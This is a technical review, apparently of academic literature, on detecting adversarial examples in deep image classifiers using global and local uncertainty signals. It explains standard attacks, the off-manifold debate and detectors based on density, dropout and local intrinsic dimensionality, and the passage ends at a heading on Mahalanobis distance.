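# Global and local uncertainty as signals for detecting adversarial examples in deep classifiers

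## Adversarial examples, the two signals and how a detector is judged

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. The input is usually a photograph. The altered picture looks the same to a person, but a network that classified the original correctly now gives it the wrong class, often with high confidence. A clean example is an input that nobody has tampered with. Researchers have known of the problem in deep image classifiers since 2013. Some have tried to train networks that are harder to fool, while others leave the network as it is and add a detector, which has to flag suspect inputs but does not have to recover their correct labels.

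Detectors can look for two traces that recur in the literature: displacement away from clean data, and an unusual reaction to small random noise. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents them together as global and local uncertainty.

### Features, logits and the decision boundary

A deep classifier passes an input x through many layers. The vector f(x) that enters the final layer holds the input's features, which are 64 numbers in the small image network that Zhou and colleagues analyse most closely. The final layer computes one score per class, called the logit, by the linear rule s_c = w_c · f(x) + b_c, where w_c is a vector of learned weights for class c and b_c is a constant. The softmax function then exponentiates the logits and divides each exponential by the sum of them all, which gives positive numbers that add up to 1 and that people read as probabilities. The label is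 the class with the largest probability, which is also the class with the largest logit because softmax preserves their order.

The decision boundary is the set of points where the two top classes tie. Because the last layer is linear, the boundary between any two classes is flat in feature space. To find the distance to the decision boundary, Zhou and colleagues subtract the rival class's logit from the winner's, divide by the length of w_winner − w_rival, the difference between the two classes' weight vectors, and take the smallest result over all rivals. Suppose a two-class network gives a picture a logit of 3 for cat and 1 for dog, which softmax converts to probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. If the difference between the weight vectors has length 0.5, the picture's features lie (3 − 1)/0.5 = 4 units from the boundary.

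Those are units of feature space. In pixel space the boundary is generally not flat, and the layers between the pixels and the features can turn a change too small to see into a large change in the features.

### The attack as an optimisation problem

Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's output is. The common choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. For the cat picture it is 0.13; at a tie between cat and dog it would be 0.69. An attacker runs this process in reverse. The network stays fixed, and the attacker looks for the adversarial perturbation ζ that solves

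maximise L(f(x + ζ), y) over ζ, subject to ‖ζ‖ₚ ≤ ε,

where L is the loss, f here stands for the whole network, y is the correct label and ε is the perturbation budget. The subscript p says how to measure the size of the change. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, list the three usual ways: L0 counts the altered pixels, L2 is ordinary Euclidean distance, and L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value. Under L∞ a budget of 4/255 lets every pixel value move by up to four steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. A high loss alone does not make an adversarial example. By the definition of Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, the classifier must label the original correctly and the altered version wrongly, and the altered version must stay within the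 budget.

Four attacks turn up in nearly every test of a detector.

- FGSM, the fast gradient sign method of *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and moves every pixel once, by ε, in the direction that raises the loss.
- PGD, projected gradient descent, which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) uses to solve the maximisation above, takes many smaller steps, often from a random start, and after each one pulls the input back inside the budget.
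- C&W, Carlini and Wagner's own attack, looks for the smallest change that makes a chosen wrong class win by a set margin κ in the logits.
- AutoAttack, from Croce and Hein, runs four attacks that need no tuning: two versions of PGD that choose their own step size, a third gradient-based attack named FAB, and Square Attack, a random search that needs no gradients.

### Two signals

The features of clean inputs can be pictured as a cloud with one lobe per class and boundaries running through the gaps between lobes. A point pushed out of the cloud into empty space shows global uncertainty, meaning that it lies far from clean data. A batch of such points will spread differently from a clean batch. Zhou and colleagues allow for adversarial features to be either more or less dispersed than clean ones, and their average need not shift.

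Local uncertainty is the amount by which a network's features or outputs change when small random noise is added to a single input. If an adversarial example has only just crossed a decision boundary, its outputs vary considerably when noise is added repeatedly, and the label may flip back to the correct one.

Global and local uncertainty need not occur together. *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (Feinman, Curtin and colleagues, 2017) describes three places where an adversarial example might land. It assumes that the example leaves the data manifold, the thin region where clean data lie, though this is still in dispute. The example may cross the boundary and stop far from any data of the wrong class. It then shows global uncertainty, and also local uncertainty if it is close to the boundary. It may instead land near the boundary and near data of both classes, where distance is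 little help and only its reaction to noise can reveal it. Or it may land in what the paper calls a pocket, close to the wrong class's data and well away from the boundary. Both signals are weak there, so an attacker who knows the detector has good reason to aim for a pocket.

The remaining combination is displacement from the data without a nearby boundary. *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (Smith and Gal, 2018) discusses a familiar example, "fooling images", which are meaningless patterns that a network labels with confidence even though they are far from all training data by any reasonable measure. They are not strictly adversarial examples, since no correctly labelled original lies close by.

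Zhou and colleagues varied the two signals one at a time on a toy classifier with two input coordinates and a straight boundary. When they widened the spread of the query points and held the distance to the boundary fixed, their measure of spread rose and their measure of noise response stayed at zero. When they moved the points closer to the boundary and held the spread fixed, the measure of noise response rose and the measure of spread did not. The two quantities are therefore separable in principle, though such a simple example proves little about real networks.

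Which signal an attack leaves depends partly on its settings. An iterative attack can stop at the first step that changes the label, as Feinman and colleagues point out, or continue and push the input deeper into the wrong class. In C&W, the margin κ controls how far the input goes. At κ = 0 the example is so close to the boundary that another slight change may undo the misclassification, according to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019). A larger κ makes the example more stable and so weakens the local signal. A detector that does well against C&W at κ = 0 has therefore been tested on the easiest case for noise-based detection.

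### What "uncertainty" means here

The word "uncertainty" is a little unfortunate here, because readers tend to equate global and local uncertainty with machine learning's standard pair, epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty, in Smith and Gal's account, comes from lack of knowledge, because the training data have not constrained the model enough in a given region. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data themselves. For example, a handwritten digit that could be a 1 or a 7 stays ambiguous however many digits the network is trained on.

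*Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) describes and then criticises the usual way to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. The method needs several predictions for the same input, for instance from several networks or from one network run repeatedly with random units switched off. Entropy measures how evenly a prediction divides its probability among the classes. Total uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged prediction, the aleatoric part is the average entropy of the separate predictions, and the epistemic part is the difference between the two. If two networks both answer 50/50 between a 1 and a 7, the total is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. If one network is certain of a 1 and the other is certain of a 7, the averaged prediction is still 50/50 and the total is still 1 bit, but all of it is epistemic.

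Global uncertainty can differ from epistemic uncertainty, though people understandably equate them. *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty* (2023) notes that some methods measure epistemic uncertainty by distance or density in feature space, the same quantity a global detector uses. Smith and Gal observe that an attack tends to lower the entropy of the prediction because it raises the probability of a wrong class. This entropy measures total uncertainty, which the epistemic part can never exceed. The epistemic estimate must therefore be low when an attack produces a very confident wrong answer, wherever the input lies relative to clean data. Global uncertainty is closer to what Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, call distributional uncertainty, which arises when test inputs come from a different distribution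 than the training data.

An ambiguous digit has high aleatoric uncertainty and probably high local uncertainty too, because it is likely to sit near a decision boundary, where noise can change the predicted label. If an attacker pushes a legible 7 just across the boundary, its predicted label is also fragile, so local uncertainty is high even though the image is not ambiguous to a person. Smith and Gal warn that ambiguous clean inputs will trigger a detector based on predictive entropy, and they are likely to trigger one based on noise response too. The local signal is also measured differently from dropout and ensemble estimates, since it perturbs the input to a fixed network instead of varying the network.

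The standard pair, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, is harder to separate than the definitions suggest. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, recounts a finding that aleatoric estimators detect out-of-distribution inputs about as well as epistemic estimators do, although this is supposedly an epistemic task. The paper concludes that no exact split exists. Global and local uncertainty avoid this problem because both are geometric quantities that one can compute without deciding where a model's uncertainty comes from.

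### Judging a detector that looks at one input at a time

A per-example detector gives each input a score and flags the input if the score passes a threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of adversarial examples it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean inputs it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. Plotting one rate against the other for every threshold gives the ROC curve. The area under this curve, the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial example scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5. For example, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports AUCs of 0.982 against PGD, 0.972 against AutoAttack and 0.880 against FGSM on a standard small-image classifier.

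A detector can have a high AUC and still catch no attacks at a low false-alarm rate. Suppose 2% of clean inputs score above every adversarial example and the other 98% score below them all. The AUC is 0.98, but a threshold that allows only 1% false alarms must fall among those high-scoring clean inputs, above every adversarial example, so the detector catches nothing. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) found something similar in tests of jailbreak detectors for language models. In one case, the detection rate for a family of attacks ranged from 0 to 1 across random draws of the set-up, while the overall AUC hardly changed.

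A detection rate alone is no better, because a detector that flags everything scores 100%. In *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), one detector catches nearly all attacks in a series of tests at large budgets, but with false-alarm rates of 16% to 100%. The informative figure is the true-positive rate at a fixed, low false-alarm rate. *NeuroTrace* (Ben Hmida and Khan, 2026) reports this rate at 1% false alarms, as well as the AUC and the false-alarm rate at which a detector catches 95% of attacks. Its image tests use 200 clean inputs per attack, so the 1% point depends on the two highest-scoring clean images. *VoteAlign* (Wan and Yang, 2026) sets the threshold on one collection of clean images and tests on 100,000 other clean images. Its detector flagged 27 of those and caught 99.97% of successful PGD attacks, while the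 strongest rival flagged 89 and caught 95.56%. The attacks targeted only the classifier, so these results don't show how well the detectors work against an attacker who also tries to evade them.

A detector's measured performance also depends on which attacks are counted. Wan and Yang include only those that turn a correct label into a wrong one. Malinin and Gales prefer to count attempts that both change the label and escape detection. If 40 of 100 attempts fool the classifier and the detector catches 30 of those 40, the detection rate is 75% and the attacker's joint success rate is 10%.

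### Judging a test on a batch

Unlike a per-example detector, a batch test checks whether a reference set of clean inputs and a batch of incoming queries could have come from the same distribution. Its main advantage is that weak evidence can add up over many inputs. An alarm does not identify which inputs are adversarial, so Zhou and colleagues suggest running a per-example detector on any batch that fails. An alarm also does not prove an attack, since a harmless change in the data can also make the two distributions differ.

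The test computes a statistic that grows as the two sets diverge, and a permutation test sets its threshold from the inputs at hand. Suppose each input is described by its distance from the centre of the clean features. Five reference inputs have distances 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and three queries have 8, 9 and 10. The statistic is the absolute difference between the two averages, 9 − 3 = 6. If the queries are clean, the labels "reference" and "query" are arbitrary, and all 56 ways of dividing the eight numbers into five and three were equally likely. The largest differences they produce are 6, 5.2 and 4.67. To keep false alarms at or below 5%, the test may reject for at most two of the 56 divisions, so the threshold is the third-largest difference, 4.67. The observed 6 exceeds it, so the test flags the batch. If the queries' distances had been scattered among those of the reference inputs, the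 observed difference would not have stood out from those of the other divisions.

Realistic sample sizes allow too many divisions to list, so Zhou and colleagues draw 100 random shuffles per test. They flag a batch when (1 + k)/101 is at most 0.05, where k is the number of shuffles whose statistic is at least as large as the real one, so k can be at most 4. If the batch is clean and comes from the same distribution as the reference set, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5% for any statistic and any number of shuffles, though with fewer than 19 shuffles the test can never reject. A poorly chosen statistic lowers the test's power, which is the share of adversarial batches it flags at the chosen false-alarm rate. A statistic that doesn't respond to the attack still flags roughly 5% of adversarial batches, so a power of 0.05 amounts to no detection.

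False-alarm rates for batch tests and per-example detectors are not directly comparable. If 100,000 clean inputs are split into 2,000 batches of 50, a 5% false-alarm rate allows about 100 false alarms, each of which flags 50 clean inputs. Wan and Yang's detector, which tests one image at a time, raised 27 false alarms on 100,000 clean images. An operator can set a stricter level for a batch test, but a level of 0.1% requires at least 999 shuffles per batch, and the test will miss more attacks.

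## Whether adversarial inputs lie off the data manifold

A detector can use global uncertainty only if an attack changes where inputs lie relative to clean data. The off-manifold hypothesis is the usual reason to expect this change. In Smith and Gal's wording, adversarial images lie off the manifold of natural images, in regions where the model makes "unconstrained extrapolations". Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, call this a conjecture. It remains one, because experiments support the hypothesis on some data and contradict it on others.

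### Why leaving the manifold is cheap

Photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pixel arrays. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so it is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. Nearly every point in that space looks like television static. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) estimate the dimension of the natural images in a class at about 10 by one measure and about 20 by another. The first measure is the number of directions that carry most of the variance. The second estimates the degrees of freedom from distances between near neighbours, and it comes out too low when the sample is small. The true figure may well be higher, but both estimates are far below 3,072.

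Training penalises mistakes on the training images and constrains the network's output very little elsewhere. Salvatore and colleagues started from random static and followed the gradient until a standard classifier gave a chosen class more than 90% probability. The resulting set of images had a dimension of about 3,060, and the images still looked like static. The region that the network confidently labels "cat" therefore extends in almost every direction, and the images that people recognise as cats occupy a very small part of the space.

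Malinin and Gales conclude that a decision boundary crosses the manifold where it separates classes but also continues into the space outside. A picture of a dog may therefore be far from the boundary along the manifold, yet very close to it for an attacker who can leave the manifold. The perturbation budget does not restrict the direction of the perturbation.

In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) offer an explanation for why a linear boundary would run so close to the data. Suppose the data have a standard deviation of 1 along one direction, which the classifier uses to tell two classes apart, and of only 0.001 along a second. If a boundary almost perpendicular to the first direction is tilted by 72 degrees, the classifier then relies mostly on the second. By Tanay and Griffin's formula, only 0.2% of the points change their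 label, because the data hardly extend in the second direction, so accuracy on clean data would not reveal the tilt.

The distance to the boundary, however, changes a great deal. For a point one standard deviation from the centre along the first direction, it falls from 0.99 to 0.16. The shortest path across the boundary now runs almost entirely along the second direction, and it takes the point about 150 of that direction's standard deviations away from the clean data. A global detector tests for this kind of displacement, which is small in Euclidean distance but very large relative to the variation in clean data.

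Something similar seems to happen with the curved boundaries of deep networks. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, trained a network on red and blue points arranged in a chessboard pattern on a flat sheet inside a cube. The boundary lay almost flat against the sheet, with shallow dimples that passed below the red clusters and above the blue ones, rather than rising through the sheet as a wall between them. The shortest way to change a point's label was therefore to move it straight up or down, off the sheet. This would also explain why adversarial perturbations usually look like static and not like the target class, since a direction at right angles to all natural images need not resemble anything.

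Both accounts suggest that how far adversarial examples lie off the manifold depends on how the classifier was trained. In Shamir and colleagues' model, adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images with their correct labels, makes the dimples deeper, so the shortest path across the decision boundary runs partly along the manifold. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that such training removes the boundary's tilt and keeps adversarial examples closer to the image manifold. If so, making a network harder to fool in this way may also weaken the signal that a global detector gets from a perturbation of a given size.

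### Tests on data whose manifold is known

Nobody has a formula for the manifold of natural photographs, so the hypothesis is hard to test directly. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) instead generated their own data by randomly shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces. Because they knew the process that produced every clean image, they could search for the clean image closest to any adversarial one, keeping the letter and typeface fixed. After a PGD attack, the closest clean image was almost always the original, and its distance from the adversarial example was about the full length of the perturbation, which means the attack had left the manifold nearly at right angles. They found the same on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, where they approximated the manifold around each image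 from its 50 nearest neighbours.

The near-right angle between adversarial perturbations and the manifold is weaker evidence for detection than it looks. With letter and typeface fixed, the synthetic images have six degrees of freedom in a space of 28 × 28 = 784 pixel values. A random perturbation would have on average 6/784 of its squared length along the manifold, less than 1%, so it too would leave nearly at right angles. Camera grain also takes a photograph off the manifold. Smith and Gal found that some measures of uncertainty respond to harmless off-manifold images, such as blends of two pictures, in the same way as to adversarial ones. Detection requires adversarial displacements to differ from these harmless ones, and the experiment on letters does not test whether they do.

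Stutz and colleagues also built adversarial examples that stay on the manifold. They used an encoder, which compresses an image into a short code z, and a decoder, which turns a code back into an image. Their attack changes the code instead of the pixels:

maximise L(f(dec(z + ζ)), y) over ζ, subject to ‖ζ‖∞ ≤ η,

where dec is the decoder and η limits the change to the code. For the synthetic letters the known generating process serves as the decoder. For real images they trained a separate encoder and decoder for each class, so that the altered image should still belong to its original class. The resulting changes make visual sense: a letter rotates, or a handwritten 8 loses its tail.

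These on-manifold examples were much harder to find than ordinary ones. Stutz and colleagues regard them as generalisation errors, and they have good evidence for this. When they trained on more images, the test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks fell together, while ordinary attacks succeeded about as often as before. Malinin and Gales call on-manifold cases "natural adversarial attacks" and argue that no classifier can avoid them entirely, because some of the ambiguity is in the data itself. Distance from the manifold cannot detect them, but an attacker who can change any pixel can usually find an off-manifold example more easily.

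Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) found adversarial examples on the data manifold itself in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, often cited as *Adversarial Spheres*. Their clean data lie on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the class of a point is the sphere it lies on. They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points and found no errors on 20 million new ones. They then ran PGD, rescaling the point to its original radius after every step so that it stayed on its sphere and its correct label did not change. The attack still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from randomly chosen points on the inner sphere. Two random points on that sphere are typically about 1.41 apart.

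A theorem in the same paper explains why the errors are so close. If a classifier has accuracy p on the inner sphere in n dimensions, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error cannot exceed roughly

Φ⁻¹(p)/√n,

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a share p of a standard normal distribution lies. For 99% accuracy in 500 dimensions this gives 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10. For one error in a million it gives 0.21, so a ten-thousandfold reduction in errors only doubles the distance. The reason is that almost all the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies near any equator one cares to draw. Even if the errors form the most compact region possible, a cap around one pole, the cap has to reach almost to the equator to hold 1% of the surface, and it then lies close to nearly every point. The bound holds for any classifier whatsoever. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that on such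 data there is "no hope of finding some identifying characteristic" that would give tampering away.

The spheres are a counterexample to the claim that adversarial examples must lie off the manifold, but they are much weaker evidence about where attacks on photographs usually land. A sphere in 500 dimensions is itself 499-dimensional, so an input can leave it in only one direction, whereas natural images are estimated to occupy at most a few dozen dimensions in a space of thousands. The bound on the average distance to the nearest error also loosens quickly as the dimension falls. With a 1% error rate in 20 dimensions, it allows an average distance of about 0.5. Gilmer and colleagues' attack found no errors in fully trained models in fewer than 100 dimensions.

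The theorem also does not explain why real image classifiers are so fragile. On the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical error region that contained 1% of the data and whose average distance from the data was 6.59. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3, so it was far more fragile than its error rate required. Errors are avoidable even on the spheres. A simpler network with unlimited training data learned a perfect boundary there, and *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method that makes almost no errors on them, with or without an attack.

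### Perturbations that carry information about the class

Another challenge is to the idea that a classifier's behaviour away from the data is arbitrary. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that attacks exploit "non-robust features", patterns that predict the label in clean data but that a small perturbation can reverse. (They use "feature" for any function of the input, not only the vector before the final layer.) Training rewards a classifier for using any pattern that predicts the label, including these, which people do not notice.

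In their main experiment, they took each CIFAR-10 training image, chose a target class at random, and perturbed the image slightly until a standard network assigned it to that class. They then relabelled the image with the target class, so a picture that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on only these apparently mislabelled images and tested it on clean images with correct labels. It reached 63.3% accuracy, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. In a harder version, the original class determined the target, so the visible content of the images was consistently paired with the wrong label. The new network still reached 43.7% accuracy.

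Ilyas and colleagues argue that the new network could learn to recognise clean cats only because the perturbations contained something that clean cats also contain. This fits poorly with Tanay and Griffin's view that the strongest adversarial examples come from overfitting along directions of low variance. The disagreement matters for detection because, if such a direction carries no information about the class, clean inputs of every class have nearly the same value along it, and any displacement stands out. But if the direction does carry information about the class, the attacker moves the dog to a value that clean cats already have, so the altered dog looks normal for its new label along that direction.

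The altered dog may still lie off the manifold, because it combines the visible shape of a dog with the faint patterns of a cat, a combination that clean photographs presumably lack. A detector would have to respond to this combination, which is harder than detecting a value that no clean input has.

Shamir and colleagues explain the same experiment without non-robust features. In their model, the first network's boundary runs just below the cats and just above the dogs. The attack moves each cat down through the boundary, and the image is relabelled as a dog. A new network trained on the moved images has to place its boundary above these lowered cats. That boundary is still below the original cats, so the new network classifies them correctly. If this is right, the result is compatible with perturbations that leave the manifold at right angles. They note that their explanation need not contradict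 the first explanation.

Later work has also narrowed the claim. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful, arguing that if they were, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates attacks that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues themselves accept that both kinds exist. So probably no single geometric description fits all adversarial examples, and a detector's success may depend on the mix that a given attack produces.

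### The manifold of images and the manifold of features

Most detectors measure distance between feature vectors rather than between images. Smith and Gal point out that pixel-wise distance is a poor guide to visual similarity, and that density models are difficult to scale to the number of dimensions in an image. The feature vectors of clean images form a second manifold, or at least a cloud of points, and an input's position relative to it can differ from its position relative to the image manifold.

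The network maps many different images to the same features. If it turns 3,072 pixel values into 64 features, then at a typical image there are at least 3,008 independent directions in which a very small step barely changes the features. An input can move off the manifold of images along any of these directions without noticeably changing the features.

In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues changed the pixels of an image x₀ by gradient descent until its features nearly matched those of an unrelated training image x. With a standard network, the result still looked more like x₀, but a detector that measured distance from clean features would score it as about as normal as x. The experiment shows that an image can have ordinary features without being an ordinary image. It had no perturbation budget, however, so it does not prove that an attacker could achieve the same match with changes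 of 4/255.

The reverse can also happen. Malinin and Gales consider photographs from other collections to be on the manifold of natural images but outside the distribution the classifier learned. Such a photograph may well produce features unlike those of any clean example, even though nobody has altered it.

One could test the image itself with a separate generative model trained on clean images. Li and colleagues object that such a model may represent images differently from the classifier, so it can miss an attack of the kind that Gilmer and colleagues ran on the spheres. They propose a single generative model that both classifies and detects. However, their fully generative classifiers were inaccurate on natural images, labelling fewer than half of the clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly.

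The choice of manifold therefore matters, because displacement in pixel space and displacement in embedding space do not imply each other. Stutz and colleagues measured displacement in pixels, whereas Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoDetect*, argue for displacement in the embedding space of models that combine images and text, where adversarial inputs lie farther on average from random clean ones.

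### What the global signal needs

A global detector can work only if the features of adversarial inputs are distributed differently from those of clean inputs, in a way that its statistic measures and by more than clean samples differ from one another. This condition is much weaker than the off-manifold hypothesis, because the images can be on or off the image manifold and their features need not move outwards.

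A per-example detector based on distance works only if a fair share of adversarial inputs land where clean features are rare. A batch test can succeed even if every input looks normal by itself. Suppose a feature's values spread evenly from −1 to 1 on clean inputs, and an attack produces values between 0.4 and 0.6. Any one of these values is unremarkable, but fifty of them together are suspicious because clean inputs would almost never cluster so tightly.

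The same reasoning qualifies Gilmer and colleagues' pessimism about finding marks that identify adversarial examples. Clean points cover each sphere uniformly, so an error on the sphere is as probable as any other point there, and no density score can single it out. But fewer than one clean point in 10 million is an error, so clean sampling would practically never produce a batch of fifty errors, and a suitable batch test could in principle detect one. A test that compared distances from the centre could not, because every error and every clean point on the inner sphere lies at distance 1.

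## Scoring one input by its distance from clean features

A per-example detector that relies on global uncertainty needs a score that changes as an input's features move into regions where clean features are rare. Researchers proposed the best-known scores between 2017 and 2019 and tested them mostly on small images, against attacks that targeted only the classifier. Those results are now mainly of historical interest, but they show how the scores differ and where each one fails.

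Two imaginary inputs, A and B, illustrate the differences. The three clean examples closest to A lie at distances 1, 2 and 4 from it in feature space, and the three closest to B lie at 3, 3.5 and 4. A is among the clean examples, while B is slightly outside them.

### Kernel density

Feinman and colleagues estimate how densely clean training examples surround an input in the last hidden layer. Their score is, up to a constant factor,

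K(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ exp(−‖f(x) − f(xᵢ)‖²/σ²),

where the sum runs over the n training examples of the class that the network predicts for x, and σ is a bandwidth that the user chooses. If an attack makes the network call a cat a dog, the score therefore compares the altered cat with real dogs. A low density is suspicious.

With a bandwidth of σ = 1, input A has a density of about 0.13 and input B has one of about 0.00004, about 3,000 times lower. With σ = 10, the densities are almost the same, at 0.93 and 0.88. If the bandwidth is too small, the estimate becomes so spiky that clean inputs fall into gaps too. The right value varies a lot between datasets. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, tuned the same score as a baseline and chose 3.79 for MNIST and 0.26 for CIFAR-10.

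Feinman and colleagues followed a few MNIST digits through the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats FGSM in small steps. The density under the original class fell, the density under the wrong class rose, and the two curves usually crossed near the step at which the label changed. On CIFAR-10, 70% of FGSM examples and 92% of C&W examples had a lower density than the original image. They also compared each adversarial example with a copy of the original that had random noise of the same size added. The adversarial example had the lower density for 70% of FGSM examples and 90% of C&W examples, so the score depends on more than the size of the change.

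### Dropout uncertainty

Density helps little when an adversarial example lands close to the wrong class's data. For such cases, Feinman and colleagues added a second score based on dropout, a training technique that switches off random units of the network. They left dropout on at test time and ran each input through the network 50 times. The score is the variance of each class's probability across these runs, averaged over the classes.

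Dropout variance worked well on attacks that stop early. When BIM stopped at the first wrong label, 83% of the CIFAR-10 examples had a higher dropout variance than their originals. When it continued for a fixed number of steps, well past the decision boundary, only 4% did. Density worked better on the attack that continued, where it was lower than the original's for 99% of the examples, compared with 76% when the attack stopped early. An input can evidently lie far from clean features and still get the same confident prediction whichever units dropout removes.

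A logistic regression on both scores reached AUCs of 0.926 on MNIST, 0.855 on CIFAR-10 and 0.902 on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. The negative class contained clean images and images with random noise.

The reversal on long attacks can make a trained detector perform worse than chance. Ma and colleagues trained one on dropout variance using FGSM examples, so it learned to classify high variance as an attack. On the longer version of BIM, its AUC was 0.027, which means that it separated the two groups almost perfectly but with the labels reversed.

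### Which part of the entropy marks distance

Smith and Gal explain what dropout variance measures. They use the usual split of total uncertainty into an aleatoric and an epistemic part, but under other names:

predictive entropy = expected entropy + mutual information.

Expected entropy, which is the prediction's entropy averaged over the dropout runs, measures the aleatoric part of the uncertainty. Mutual information measures the epistemic part, which is how much one would learn about the network's weights from the correct label.

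Near the training data, all sets of weights that fit the data must give roughly the same prediction. For an ambiguous digit, that prediction may be 50/50, which makes expected entropy high and mutual information close to zero. Far from the data, the sets of weights can disagree, so mutual information should rise. Expected entropy need not rise, because each set may make its own confident prediction. Predictive entropy is the sum of the two, so a high value could mean either that the input is ambiguous or that it is far from the training data.

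To test this, Smith and Gal took 3,000 pairs of MNIST digits from different classes and made an image halfway between each pair in two ways. Averaging the pixels gives two faint digits on top of each other, which resembles nothing in the training data. Averaging the codes of an autoencoder gives an image that still looks like a single digit, though possibly an ambiguous one. Entropy was high for both kinds, but mutual information was higher for the pixel averages, as the theory predicts. Smith and Gal also show that dropout variance is, up to a constant, the leading term in a series expansion of mutual information, which would explain why Feinman and colleagues' rather ad hoc score worked.

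The results were weaker on photographs of cats and dogs. Mutual information detected BIM with an AUC of 0.728, but predictive entropy had an AUC of 0.071 because the network was more certain about attacked images than about clean ones. Against FGSM, mutual information had an AUC of only 0.557, or 0.497 when Smith and Gal counted only the attacks that changed the label. Reversing the entropy score would give an AUC of 0.929 against BIM, but the detector would then flag confident clean images and miss any attack that stops at the decision boundary.

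Mutual information, like any estimate of epistemic uncertainty, stays low when the network is very confident in a wrong answer. Dropout also limits the estimate because it explores only weights close to one solution. Smith and Gal mapped mutual information over a two-dimensional code for MNIST images and found "holes" far from the data where the network confidently labelled nonsense images. Combining several dropout networks trained from different starting points closed some of the holes but not all.

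### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Ma and colleagues proposed a score that depends on how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance, and not on how near they are. On a flat sheet, doubling the radius of a circle quadruples the number of points inside it. In three dimensions it multiplies the number by eight. One can therefore read off the dimension from the growth rate: ln 4/ln 2 = 2 and ln 8/ln 2 = 3. Local intrinsic dimensionality, or LID, applies the same idea around a single point. If F(r) is the share of clean examples within distance r, then

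LID(r) = r F′(r)/F(r),

and the LID of the point is the limit as r shrinks to zero. In practice one estimates it from the distances r₁ to r_k of the k nearest clean neighbours:

LID ≈ −[(1/k) Σᵢ ln(rᵢ/r_k)]⁻¹.

For input A, the ratios to the largest distance are 1/4, 2/4 and 4/4. Their logarithms are −1.386, −0.693 and 0, which average −0.693, so the estimate is 1/0.693, or about 1.4. For input B, the ratios are 0.75, 0.875 and 1, the logarithms average −0.140, and the estimate is about 7.1.

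The difference comes from the gap around B. A point inside a cluster has neighbours at all distances, starting close to zero. A point outside has none closer than the edge of the cluster, and then many at nearly the same distance. Neighbours also crowd together at nearly the same distance in a high-dimensional space, where most of a ball's volume lies near its surface, so the formula gives a high estimate in both cases. The estimate would still be 7.1 if B and its neighbours all lay on one straight line.

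A gap between an input and its neighbours is enough to produce a high score. Ma and colleagues instead interpret a high score as a sign of high dimension. They argue that once an input has left its manifold, its neighbours come from several manifolds at once, which may also be true.

LID depends only on the ratios between a point's distances to its neighbours. Distances of 10, 20 and 40 give the same score as 1, 2 and 4, about 1.4, so LID can't detect a displacement that multiplies every distance by the same factor. Density detects that change but can miss differences in the ratios. Ma and colleagues give an example in which a clean point and an adversarial one have the same number of neighbours, the same average distance to them and the same kernel density, but the LID estimate is 1.53 for the clean point and 4.36 for the adversarial one.

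Their detector estimates an input's LID at every layer of the network from its nearest neighbours, typically 20, in a random batch of 100 clean examples. A logistic regression trained on adversarial, clean and randomly noised examples combines these estimates. On CIFAR-10, the detector reached an AUC of 0.989 against C&W, compared with 0.914 for both density and dropout variance. Against single-step FGSM, the AUCs were 0.824 for LID, 0.649 for density and 0.705 for dropout variance. A detector trained only on FGSM still reached 0.933 against C&W. Ma and colleagues ran the attacks with default settings and left stronger, high-confidence versions to later work.

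### Mahalanobis distance

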